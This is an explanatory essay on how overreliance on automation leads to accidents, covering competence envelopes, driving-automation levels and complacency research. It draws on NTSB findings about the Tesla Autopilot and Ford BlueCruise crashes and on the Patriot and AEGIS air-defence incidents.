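# Using machines beyond what they can decide: how overreliance on automation causes accidents

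## What a machine can decide and what overreliance means

Overreliance on automation means depending on a machine more than its abilities justify. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define automation as any technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. This includes aircraft autopilots, ship navigation systems and the software that steers a car. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined the problem since the first automated cockpits and control rooms.

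A car's software might drive on a motorway at night for three hours, holding the lane, slowing behind lorries and speeding up again, without an error that the driver could see. It might then fail to register an unlit vehicle standing still in the lane ahead, even though nothing in the car has broken. Radar in such cars commonly filters out echoes from stationary objects, because signs and bridges return them all the time, so detection depends on the camera, which captures little detail in the dark. The three hours were evidence that the car could follow a lane, but not that it could recognise a stopped vehicle. Two fatal crashes in 2024 were similar, with Ford cars running the hands-free BlueCruise system striking stationary vehicles at night.

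### The competence envelope and the operational design domain

That car had left its competence envelope, the range of situations in which a machine's decisions are reliable, whether or not anyone has written that range down. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University who has studied failures in aviation, nuclear power and intensive care, uses the term. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), he argues that every system has such an envelope because its resources are finite and its surroundings vary. He calls a system brittle if its performance collapses quickly once events push it outside its envelope.

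The limits of what a machine can decide are hard to see, partly because there are several of them. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a blog essay, contrasts Woods with the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who drew a single safety boundary towards which cost and workload push an organisation. In Woods's model there are several boundaries, and crossing any one of them can cause an accident. The car above was well inside its limits for speed, lane markings and weather, but outside them for one kind of object. The limits also move when mud gets on a lens, a junction is repainted or the software is updated. In Increment's *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), an interview, Woods describes reliability as a record of the past, which predicts the future only if the future resembles the past.

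The machine also can't be relied on to signal when it has passed the limit of what it can decide. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) revisits the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. If driving software wrongly models a lane as empty, holding speed is the correct action under that model, so the software raises no alarm.

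Woods, in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, reports that people have played down brittleness because they expected the next advance in algorithms to remove it, while systems continued to collapse suddenly. His argument that finite resources limit what any system can handle does not establish how often a given car will reach that limit, and a car that can handle a wide enough range of situations might be safe enough in practice. More troubling is his argument that the people responsible for a system tend to overestimate what it can handle. Staff who work with the system anticipate trouble and quietly fill the gaps, so others do not see how brittle it is. For example, a driver who brakes early for every stopped vehicle prevents the collisions that might have shown the manufacturer the system's limits.

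Manufacturers of driving systems write down the conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as road type, speed, weather and light. This set of conditions is called the operational design domain (ODD), and it can be broader or narrower than the envelope, which is what the machine can actually handle. If the ODD covers motorways by day and night but the software misses unlit vehicles, a driver can obey every written condition and still be outside the envelope. If the ODD is narrower than the envelope, drivers who go beyond the ODD find that the car copes, and they learn to disregard the written limits. Even a careful ODD lists only conditions, whereas the envelope also depends on events. For example, "dry motorway, below 130 km/h" does not specify what may be standing on the road.

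### Who drives at each level

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels according to how the work is split between car and person.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Person (the car may warn, or brake briefly in an emergency) | Person | Person |
| 1, driver assistance | Car does one, person does the other | Person | Person |
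| 2, partial automation | Car | Person | Person |
| 3, conditional automation | Car, within its ODD | Car | Person, when asked |
| 4, high automation | Car, within its ODD | Car | Car |
| 5, full automation | Car, wherever a person could drive | Car | Car |

The important division is between Levels 2 and 3, because a Level 2 driver must always watch the road. A Level 2 car may hold its lane more steadily than its driver would, but the driver must still look out for hazards such as a stopped vehicle. At Level 3, the driver may look away while the car is within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in, but must take over on request. At Level 4, nobody has to respond, and the car itself must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop.

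An automation level describes how work is divided between the driver and the system, not how well the system drives. It applies to a feature rather than a whole vehicle, so one car can run at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in a side street. To the driver, a Level 2 system that allows hands off the wheel feels much like a Level 3 system until something goes wrong, because the levels differ in the driver's duty, which the car's movement does not reveal.

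### Misuse, trust and complacency

The standard terms for errors in relying on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). They define use as a person's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting a machine that could help.

They trace much disuse to false alarms and to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of healthy cases. In 100,000 checks, it sounds for 99 of the 100 faults and for 999 of the 99,900 healthy cases. Only about one alarm in eleven is genuine, so an operator who starts to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to experience.

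Parasuraman and Riley use their last term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes whatever the automation leaves over. They add that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse. This matters when judging blame, because a driver's overreliance may begin with a design decision.

How to recognise overreliance is not fully settled. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) is about language models but also reviews older research. It reports a common definition, in which a person overrelies by accepting a wrong output or delegating a task they should not have delegated. The second part is more useful for understanding accidents. A Level 2 driver who reads messages for a minute on an empty road has overrelied on the car, even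 if nothing happens. Counting only wrong outputs would miss these uneventful minutes, in which the habit forms.

Ibrahim and colleagues also stress that overreliance is a behaviour, whereas Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that the machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine lead to an attitude, then to an intention, then to an act. Other factors can intervene before the act, so a person's reliance on a machine may differ from their trust in it. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to engage it, and a tired driver may leave the lane-keeping on despite doubting it, because steering is an effort. A company that measured only its customers' confidence could therefore misjudge what they do on the road. Calibration is the match between trust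 and what the machine can do in the situation at hand.

Two further terms describe failures in a person's attention and judgement. Automation complacency is checking a machine less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. For example, a ship's officer might stop comparing the displayed position with a second instrument because the two have always agreed. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing an event because the machine gave no alert. For example, a pilot might shut down the healthy engine because a display wrongly shows it as faulty.

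Researchers draw this line in different places. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after a long run of correct operation. They associated wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that set out to explain both within one theory of attention, links complacency to conditions where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. On that account, complacency has little to do with laziness, because a busy officer can reasonably look away from an instrument that has never been wrong.

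*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, which the paper describes as similar to complacency, people act on the machine's cue, or on the absence of one, without checking readily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, they know of the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. The two forms should have different remedies, because a clearer display may help an officer who never looked at the second instrument but would do little for one who saw the disagreement and still followed the computer.

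### Bainbridge's ironies

These terms describe how people use a machine. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already asked what sort of job people are left with. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, where operators sat in a control room and stepped in if the automatic control failed. She observed that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but still leave him the tasks they could not think how to automate. He gets these tasks because they are hard to specify, not because people do them well, and they tend to arise when something is already wrong.

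The same design deprives operators of the practice they need for their remaining tasks. In studies Bainbridge cited, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made the output swing back and forth around the target. This physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because how quickly people recall something depends on how often they use it. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

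A person who takes over also lacks the recent history of the process. Operators of manual plants came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in response to an alarm has no such time and must act on minimal information.

Monitoring, the other job left to people, is no easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory work on vigilance to argue that even motivated people cannot watch a source of information on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. She added that engineers install the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and has no sound basis for doing so if human judgement was inadequate for the task in the first place. Automatic control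 can also hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects until it no longer can, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Her paper is a few pages of argument with little data, and it does not show that automation makes plants or vehicles more dangerous overall. It has remained influential because later accidents kept fitting its argument. Strauch wrote a tribute in 2017 that borrows her title, *Ironies of Automation*, after a career at the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States. He concluded that the issues she raised remained unresolved. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, take her use of "irony" to mean a solution that enlarges the problem it was meant to solve. They add that the variability designers want to remove from human work also lets people cover the gaps in a design.

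The ironies Bainbridge described are more serious in a car than in the plants she knew. A company could train its plant operators on simulators, and she acknowledged that in some processes they might have several minutes to work out what was happening. The driver of a Level 2 car may have had no training in it and has only seconds to work out what is happening.

### How the accidents unfold

In accidents caused by overreliance, the machine ends up in a situation it can't handle, nobody notices, and the person who is supposed to recover the situation lacks either the understanding or the time. Both problems occur in aviation, even among trained crews. Woods summarises a 2025 study in which Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. The cues were often too ambiguous or unreliable for crews to diagnose what the automation was doing, and the critical alert could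 be lost among many others. The automation's misbehaviour could also speed events up, and it sometimes came in phases of flight that already left little time. Because the study covers only cases that went wrong, it shows where recovery breaks down but not how often crews catch such trouble early.

At 110 km/h, the car on the dark motorway covers about 30 metres every second. A driver who takes a second and a half to reach the brake, and then brakes hard on a dry road, stops in roughly 110 metres. A driver who looks up from a phone with 100 metres left will understand what is ahead but have too little time to stop, and will hit it unless there is room to swerve.

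## Setting the limits of the machine and enforcing them

A driver who looks up 100 metres before a collision can do very little to prevent it. The manufacturer has a better chance years earlier, when it decides on which roads and at what speeds the car may steer itself, and how strictly to enforce those limits.

### Writing conditions that someone can test

A heading in an operational design domain (ODD), such as weather or road type, becomes a condition only when it can be checked, which requires a quantity to measure, a threshold, a sensor or map that supplies the measurement, and an action for the car to take when the threshold is crossed. For example, the feature could switch off wherever the map shows lanes less than 3 metres wide. "Not in poor visibility" can't be checked until an engineer decides how far the camera must be able to see.

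*Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, a 2020 National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on a fatal crash, lists Tesla's conditions for using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system. According to the owner's manual, the system is meant for limited-access highways, which vehicles enter and leave only by ramps. The manual rules out cross traffic, city streets, winding roads with sharp curves, and bad weather with poor visibility. A computer could use a map to check whether a road is a limited-access highway, but the driver has to judge what counts as a sharp curve.

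Ford set tighter conditions for BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, and the car can check all of them itself. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) reports that the hands-free mode works only on "Blue Zones", stretches of limited-access highway that have detailed maps and meet set values for lane width and curve radius. The camera must detect lane markings on both sides, the driver must face the road, and the cruise speed is capped at 80 mph.

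The conditions that a car can check may leave out important hazards. One of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024 happened at about 72 mph in roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The narrowed lanes and tightened curve were still within the range Ford allowed for hands-free driving, and Ford had not restricted its use based on roadworks or their speed limits.

### A manual, a warning or a lock

The cheapest way to keep drivers inside an ODD is to state its limits in the manual. This leaves drivers free to use their judgement in unusual cases, but it fails if they never read the limits, have forgotten them, or have found that the car works well beyond them. Tesla's 2016 manual for the Model S had ten pages on driver assistance, containing 16 warnings and 4 cautions, which is a lot to remember while driving.

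A dashboard warning reaches the driver at the right moment, but it takes up attention, and each needless warning makes the next one less credible. Warnings also fail when designers tie them to the wrong condition. For example, a driver alerted for taking their hands off the wheel does not learn whether trucks may cross the road ahead.

A lock prevents the feature from working outside its conditions. The usual kind is geofencing, in which the car compares its satellite position with a map and offers the feature only on approved roads. The NTSB approved of Ford's geofence because it does not depend on the driver's compliance. The manufacturer has to pay for the maps and keep them current, and customers lose the feature on some roads where it would usually have worked.

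The effect of locking a driver out of one automated mode also depends on which other modes remain available. If a driver in Ford's hands-free mode presses the accelerator past 80 mph, the car switches to a second mode. This mode requires the driver's hands to be on the wheel, but it isn't restricted to approved roads and allows a cruise speed of 113 mph.

Evidence from aviation suggests that locks may not be the best choice everywhere. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare Airbus, whose flight controls stop pilots from exceeding certain limits, with Boeing, whose pilots can override the limits. Both companies have strong safety records, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that either approach works if design, training and operation all follow it consistently. Carmakers, however, can't count on drivers being trained. Their locks also restrict drivers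 less than Airbus's limits restrict pilots, since a driver locked out of automated steering can still drive the car.

### Why a Ford does not slow for a stopped car above 65 mph

Some limits come from a decision about which mistakes to accept. The Ford Mustang Mach-E was the model in both 2024 crashes. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles, even ones it has detected. "Stationary" means that the sensors have never registered the vehicle as moving, so the limit does not apply to a car that brakes to a stop while the Ford is following it.

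Ford told the NTSB that it made this choice because signs and bridges caused false alarms. A car that brakes hard for a bridge endangers the traffic behind it. The problem gets worse with speed because the car has to decide whether to brake from further away, where its sensors are more likely to pick out the wrong object. A car whose cruise control brakes at 3 metres per second squared, a fairly firm rate, needs about 67 metres to stop from 45 mph, 141 metres from 65 mph and 213 metres from 80 mph.

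The rest of the problem comes from base rates. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic and do not describe Ford's sensors. Suppose a fleet of cars meets 100 stopped vehicles in its lanes and passes 1,000,000 harmless stationary objects.

| Setting (illustrative) | Share of harmless objects that trigger braking | False stops | Stopped vehicles it brakes for | False stops per true stop |
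|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short range | 0.001% | 10 | 98 | 0.1 |
| Long range, same threshold | 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 11 |
| Long range, stricter threshold | 0.005% | 50 | 40 | 1.25 |
| No response | 0% | 0 | 0 | none |

In the second row, the system correctly ignores 99.9% of harmless objects, yet eleven of every twelve stops are false. The stricter threshold prevents most of the false stops, but the system then misses 60 of the 100 stopped vehicles.

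A cruise control that brakes needlessly eleven times for each vehicle that has really stopped prevents a collision only when the driver would have missed that vehicle. If drivers miss every stopped vehicle, it makes eleven needless stops for each collision it prevents, which might be acceptable at 70 mph. If they miss 1 in 10, it makes about 110, and if they miss 1 in 100, about 1,100. The case for ignoring stationary vehicles therefore depends on an attentive driver, and it weakens as drivers come to rely on the system. Hands-free steering gives them more reason to rely on it.

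Ford did not state the 65 mph rule in the owner's manual. The manual warned that the cruise control was not a crash avoidance system and that the car might not detect vehicles without tail lights at night. The speed limit was 70 mph on the Texas interstate where the other BlueCruise crash happened. A driver there could obey the speed limit, the manual and the geofence and still be driving at a speed where the cruise control would not slow for a stopped car.

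The car had a separate automatic emergency brake which, according to the manual, could respond to stationary vehicles at any speed above 3 mph. But it needed a high-confidence detection from its radar and camera combined. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to react to a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes.

Standards have since become stricter. A 2024 US rule requires automatic emergency brakes to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight and darkness. The brakes must at least activate at up to 90 mph. Most new cars must comply by September 2029. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, now tests cruise control against stationary vehicles at up to 130 km/h (about 81 mph).

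Braking late is a possible compromise, because an object is easier to identify close up. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that brakes fully 146 feet (45 metres) from a stopped vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph. In a crash study that the NTSB cites, the chance of serious or fatal injury is 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

### Williston and Delray Beach

Ford's customers could not have known about the 65 mph rule. Tesla told its customers in the manual that Autopilot was unsuitable for roads with crossing traffic, but two drivers died using it on such roads.

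On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a man was driving a Tesla Model S along US-27A near Williston, Florida, in clear weather. The road is divided, with two lanes each way, but side roads meet it and vehicles may turn across it. An oncoming truck turned left in front of him. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph. The impact tore off the roof and killed him. According to the NTSB, neither he nor the car braked, and the car's data showed no sign that the system had identified the truck. He had last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, to raise the cruise speed. Federal investigators estimated that the trailer had been visible for at least seven seconds.

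Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In that time, the system detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and followed six of those warnings with a chime. Each time, he responded enough to clear the warning. Kahn and colleagues write that he had been watching a film. The NTSB found no evidence that he was using any of his devices, but the phone and one laptop were too damaged to be sure.

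Tesla's software already limited the car's speed according to the type of road. Earlier in the trip, the driver had used State Road 24, a two-lane road with no central divider. The software classed it as "non-preferred" and held the car to 5 mph above the speed limit. It classed US-27A as "preferred" and would have allowed 90 mph. This classification depended on whether the road had a central divider, but the manual's condition was the absence of crossing traffic. US-27A had a central divider, but it also had crossing traffic.

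The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance. It said Autopilot's design contributed because it let the car driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla advised against. The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated separately and found no defect. In September 2016 Tesla shortened the time before the first hands-off alert at higher speeds, and made Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, unavailable for up to an hour after three alerts.

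These changes did not prevent the crash of a Tesla Model 3 at Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. The driver was on his usual route to work, a little before dawn, on a highway with 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. He switched on the cruise control 12.3 seconds before the crash, at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone, and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. A truck pulled out of a farm entrance and crossed in front of him at about 11 mph. Neither he nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer.

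Autopilot detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds before the crash. According to the NTSB, the first alert at that speed would have come after about 25 seconds, or nearly half a mile of driving. Tesla's emergency brake was not designed for crossing traffic and did not activate.

The two crashes were similar, but hands-off alerts failed to prevent them for different reasons. At Williston, the alerts had plenty of time to work, but the driver had learned to respond to them without watching the road. At Delray Beach, Autopilot had been steering for under ten seconds, which is too short for any reasonable hands-off alert. It is also too short for automated steering to have dulled the driver's attention on that trip, although he may have become less attentive on earlier ones. A lock that kept Autopilot from running on roads with crossing traffic would have kept it off in both cases.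 It is less certain that the car drivers would then have survived, because both truck drivers failed to give way and people also miss trucks when they are steering for themselves.

### Recommendation H-17-41 and the replies

After the Williston crash, the NTSB issued safety recommendation H-17-41, which asked Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla to build in safeguards that limit automated control systems to the conditions they were designed for. By January 2020, according to the NTSB, Tesla had sent no official reply, and the board had rated the replies from the other five manufacturers acceptable.

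During another investigation, into a 2018 crash at Mountain View, California, Tesla argued that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It added that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive. This follows from the driver's duty at Level 2, but it requires drivers to judge where software will work without being able to inspect it. A driver could not learn of a rule like Ford's by watching the road, or discover that an emergency brake ignores crossing traffic. Tesla's own manual had also named the roads for which the system was intended.

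The NTSB had asked NHTSA, in a companion recommendation, to develop a way of checking that manufacturers built such safeguards. NHTSA answered that it had no plans to do so and would act if it found a defect. It later examined nearly a thousand Autopilot crashes, after which Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and conceded that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Kahn and colleagues describe the remedy as a software update with more prominent alerts, extra checks when the driver turns on Autosteer, and suspension of the feature for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. These measures work mainly on the driver's attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether they were adequate.

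Ford made no Level 2 cars in 2017, so NTSB did not send it H-17-41, but Ford's geofence does much of what NTSB recommended. Less had changed elsewhere by March 2026. NTSB found that there were no comprehensive federal guidelines or industry best practices for Level 2 systems, since the government's policy on automated vehicles covered only Levels 3 to 5. It asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and to cap how far above the speed limit the system will cruise.

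### Patriot and AEGIS

The armed forces can control the use of a machine much more closely than a carmaker can, because they choose the operators, train them and write their orders. The US Army and Navy each have an air-defence system that can find a target by radar, classify it and fire at it without human input. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services limit that capability.

The Army's Patriot system classifies each radar track as friendly, unknown or hostile. Its rules use the track's position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an automatic radio query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer. In semi-automatic mode, the system picks out and ranks threats, and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a person stops it.

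During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified both as incoming missiles. Such systems infer what an object is from how it moves and whether it answers an identification signal, so a friendly aircraft on the wrong path with no valid reply can look like a threat. As with the stationary car, even a small error rate produces a high share of false targets when the sky holds many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles. Ford dealt with its false alarms by having the car do nothing. But a real missile may destroy a battery that does not fire, and the Army leaned towards firing.

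Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and found that its operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission. The system operated among many friendly aircraft under procedures designed for engaging missiles quickly. The crews' training, which critics found emphasised rote drills over judgement, made matters worse.

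Requiring human approval did not solve this problem. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved the shot at a wrongly identified track. A crew trained to react fast and trust the display will tend to confirm whatever it shows, so the choice between automatic and semi-automatic mode mattered less than it appeared to.

The Navy's system, AEGIS, has nearly the same automatic functions, and crews can activate some of them separately. They can let it query unknown aircraft in a chosen area, for example, while people still decide what each track is. Several qualified sailors work on identifying a contact, even when the system could do it alone. A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that the identification equipment might be faulty. It told them to have other air units look at a contact that gave no reply or, if time was short, to assume it was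 an enemy.

In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all of the nearly 300 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. The crew failed to use the system's correct output, the reverse of what happened with Patriot.

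Comparing the two services shows that similar machines can have quite different limits in practice, depending on default settings, staffing and drills. It also suggests that requiring a person's approval can't make up for a poorly set limit unless that person has the time and training to refuse. These cases are not a fair basis for ranking the services, because the incidents are few, the ships and batteries faced different threats, and the death tolls depend mostly on what kind of aircraft was hit.

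### Why organisations stretch the limits

These limits could have ended up where they did without anyone at Ford or in the Army being reckless. Rasmussen's idea of a safety boundary helps to explain why. According to Surfing Complexity, he compared people at work to gas particles, whose small random movements become a drift once cost and workload push them in one direction. People do not know exactly where the boundary is, so they act on where they think it is, which may be beyond the real one.

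Cost and deadlines can affect which limits a machine is given and how they are enforced. Ford sells hands-free BlueCruise by subscription, so leaving out roads makes the product less attractive, but Ford has to map every road it adds. A manufacturer can write a caution in a manual in an afternoon, whereas a lock to enforce the limit needs engineering, testing and often a delay. An army has to fight with the software it has when the war starts. None of this proves that money or deadlines decided any particular limit, and Ford's stated reason for the 65 mph rule was false braking.

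The effect of past success is better documented. A few weeks before the Williston crash, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot and praised it in an email. He wrote that he had become so comfortable that he missed exits while busy with emails and calls, though he knew this was not a recommended use. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War had a similar effect on its crews twelve years later.

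Test results can mislead in the same way. The 2022 Mach-E did well in the crash-avoidance tests of its day, but the US government tested automatic braking for a stopped vehicle only up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP up to about 50 mph. Ford's hands-free mode ran at up to 80 mph. The results were therefore weak evidence of how well the car would brake for a stopped vehicle at motorway speed, and anyone who took them as general proof of competence would have greatly overestimated the car's limits.

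Woods argues that the pressure to be faster, better and cheaper makes a system brittle near its limits. He wants systems that can adapt as they approach a limit. A car, for example, might slow down and demand more of the driver's attention when it enters roadworks. BlueCruise could not do either in response to roadworks alone, and the NTSB suggested lowering the permitted cruise speed there as a first step.

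### Would drivers give up on a car with tight locks?

Manufacturers can reply that if a strict lock keeps switching the feature off, annoyed drivers will stop using it and lose whatever protection it gave them. This argument has a reasonable basis in Parasuraman and Riley's work on false alarms and disuse. Whether it holds for driving systems depends on what drivers lose when they stop using the feature.

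A driver who stops using Level 2 automated steering because of a geofence probably loses some comfort but little safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features. According to the NTSB, the Level 2 cars did not crash less, and the institute concluded that such systems are mainly a convenience. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems could do better, but no one has yet shown that they do.

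Research does show that emergency braking reduces crashes, so the manufacturers' argument is a good one for this function. If a car brakes for bridges often enough, its owner may switch the function off for each trip, as Mach-E owners can, and will then lack it when a real hazard appears. The argument supports Ford's worry about false braking far better than it supports Tesla's refusal to restrict Autopilot by road type.

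Some evidence also suggests that buyers and reviewers tolerate a geofence. Consumer Reports and the IIHS both rated BlueCruise, which has one, favourably against its rivals. However, ratings do not measure how often owners use a feature, and a lock might still push some owners into a less restricted mode, as Ford's lock can above 80 mph. A manufacturer could answer much of this from its own records by adding a road-type lock to some cars and comparing their owners with other owners on how often they use each mode, disable emergency braking, and crash. In the meantime, it can restrict automated steering to suitable roads and leave emergency braking on everywhere, so that a driver who finds the lock irritating loses only the steering.

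## Deciding whether a person can do the job that is left

A geofence keeps automated steering off unsuitable roads, but on a suitable road the driver still has to do whatever the car does not. Before they sell the car, designers can examine this remaining job by listing everything the machine leaves undone within its permitted conditions. For each item, they ask whether a person can notice the need to act, understand what is wrong and act in time. If a person can't do all three, the designers have to change something, for example by lowering the permitted speed or automating that item too.

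### Listing what the machine leaves undone

In the plants that Bainbridge described, an operator could call someone more experienced when the automation went wrong, but a driver has nobody to call. The table below gives rough judgements from applying the procedure to a Level 2 car like the Ford in the 2024 crashes.

| What the car leaves to the driver | Can the driver notice? | Can the driver understand? | Is there time to act? |
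|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a stopped vehicle at 70 mph | Yes, if watching, but late if the vehicle is unlit | Only if the driver knows that the cruise control will ignore it | A few seconds |
| Slowing to the speed limit in roadworks | Yes, if watching for signs | Yes | Usually plenty |
| Steering when the lane markings run out | Yes, if watching | Usually | Very little on a curve |
| Judging whether heavy rain has blinded the camera | The rain, but not its effect on the camera | Not without a display | Unknown, because the driver cannot tell when the problem began |

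Most of these answers depend on whether the driver is watching the road. A designer who assumes the driver is attentive will therefore approve most of the list, but automating the steering may make the driver less attentive.

### Fitts's list and what it leaves out

An older method compares people with machines one function at a time. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that covered which functions people should perform and which machines should. It listed people as better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement, and machines as better at responding quickly and precisely, doing repetitive work, calculating and doing many things at once. According to Hollnagel and Dekker, the list later became known as MABA-MABA, for "men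 are better at, machines are better at".

The list gives sensible answers to some questions. For instance, a computer will hold a car in its lane for three hours more steadily than a person will. But the list compares a person and a machine doing the same fixed task, and Dekker and Woods objected in 2002 that the task does not stay fixed. They argued that handing a function to a machine changes the work people still do and gives them new strengths and weaknesses.

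A driver has to look at the road to steer, so when the car takes over the steering, the driver loses a reason to watch the traffic. Someone using Fitts's list would count the change as a gain, because the machine steers more steadily. They would miss the driver's lost reason to look, because nobody had listed looking at the road as a separate function.

Automation can also create work that nobody planned. Hollnagel and Dekker describe a 1996 study in which Cook and Woods watched anaesthetic teams adapt to new patient-monitoring technology in heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams needed a display that the equipment did not show by default. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors and opened the right window. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to set it up again every time.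 A list made at the design stage would not have included this job, so designers also need to watch people using the machine and revise the list.

Bainbridge similarly complained that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. She cited a study by Ephrath in which operators did worse with a computer's help. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

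Researchers have since replaced the two columns of Fitts's list with finer scales of automation. According to *To automate or not to automate*, these scales were mostly descriptive and gave designers no guidance on how or why to assign a task to a person or a machine. *Designing automation for human use* (2010) proposes making this choice based on how it affects human performance. That requires experiments on how people perform when a machine does part of the work.

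### What monitoring does to attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two such experiments in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people worked at a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

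After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. High reliability alone cannot explain the result, because the constant group included people whose routine was always poor. The constant group seems to have relaxed once the routine became predictable, while changes in the routine's performance may have kept the other group checking.

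The two manual tasks also mattered. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability was constant, so the lapses came from competition for attention and not from an inability to watch a gauge. This is more encouraging than the half-hour limit on watching that Bainbridge took from older vigilance research. It does not refute that limit, because the sessions lasted only half an hour and the routine failed many times more often than a car or an autopilot does. The experiment shows that people check a predictable machine less when they are busy, but not how well someone with nothing else to do would watch for a failure that comes once a year. Even a person employed to watch may look away, as Uber's test operator did before the fatal crash at Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

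Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail on purpose to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. She also doubted that making operators keep a log would help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

People may look at the right place and still not understand what is happening. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris studied it with a navigation task in which an expert system gave different amounts of help, from none to full control. When the system failed, people who had been working with full automation took longer to decide and understood the situation less well than people who had been doing the task by hand. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm. The people using full automation had been following the system's choices without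 working through the reasons, and the task was too short for them to have forgotten how to navigate. The experiment did not put anyone in danger, though, and people may watch a machine more closely when a mistake could hurt them.

Strauch cites a similar finding by Wickens and Kessel, whose participants detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one. People who are monitoring have to see that the response is wrong because they can't feel it as they would when steering.

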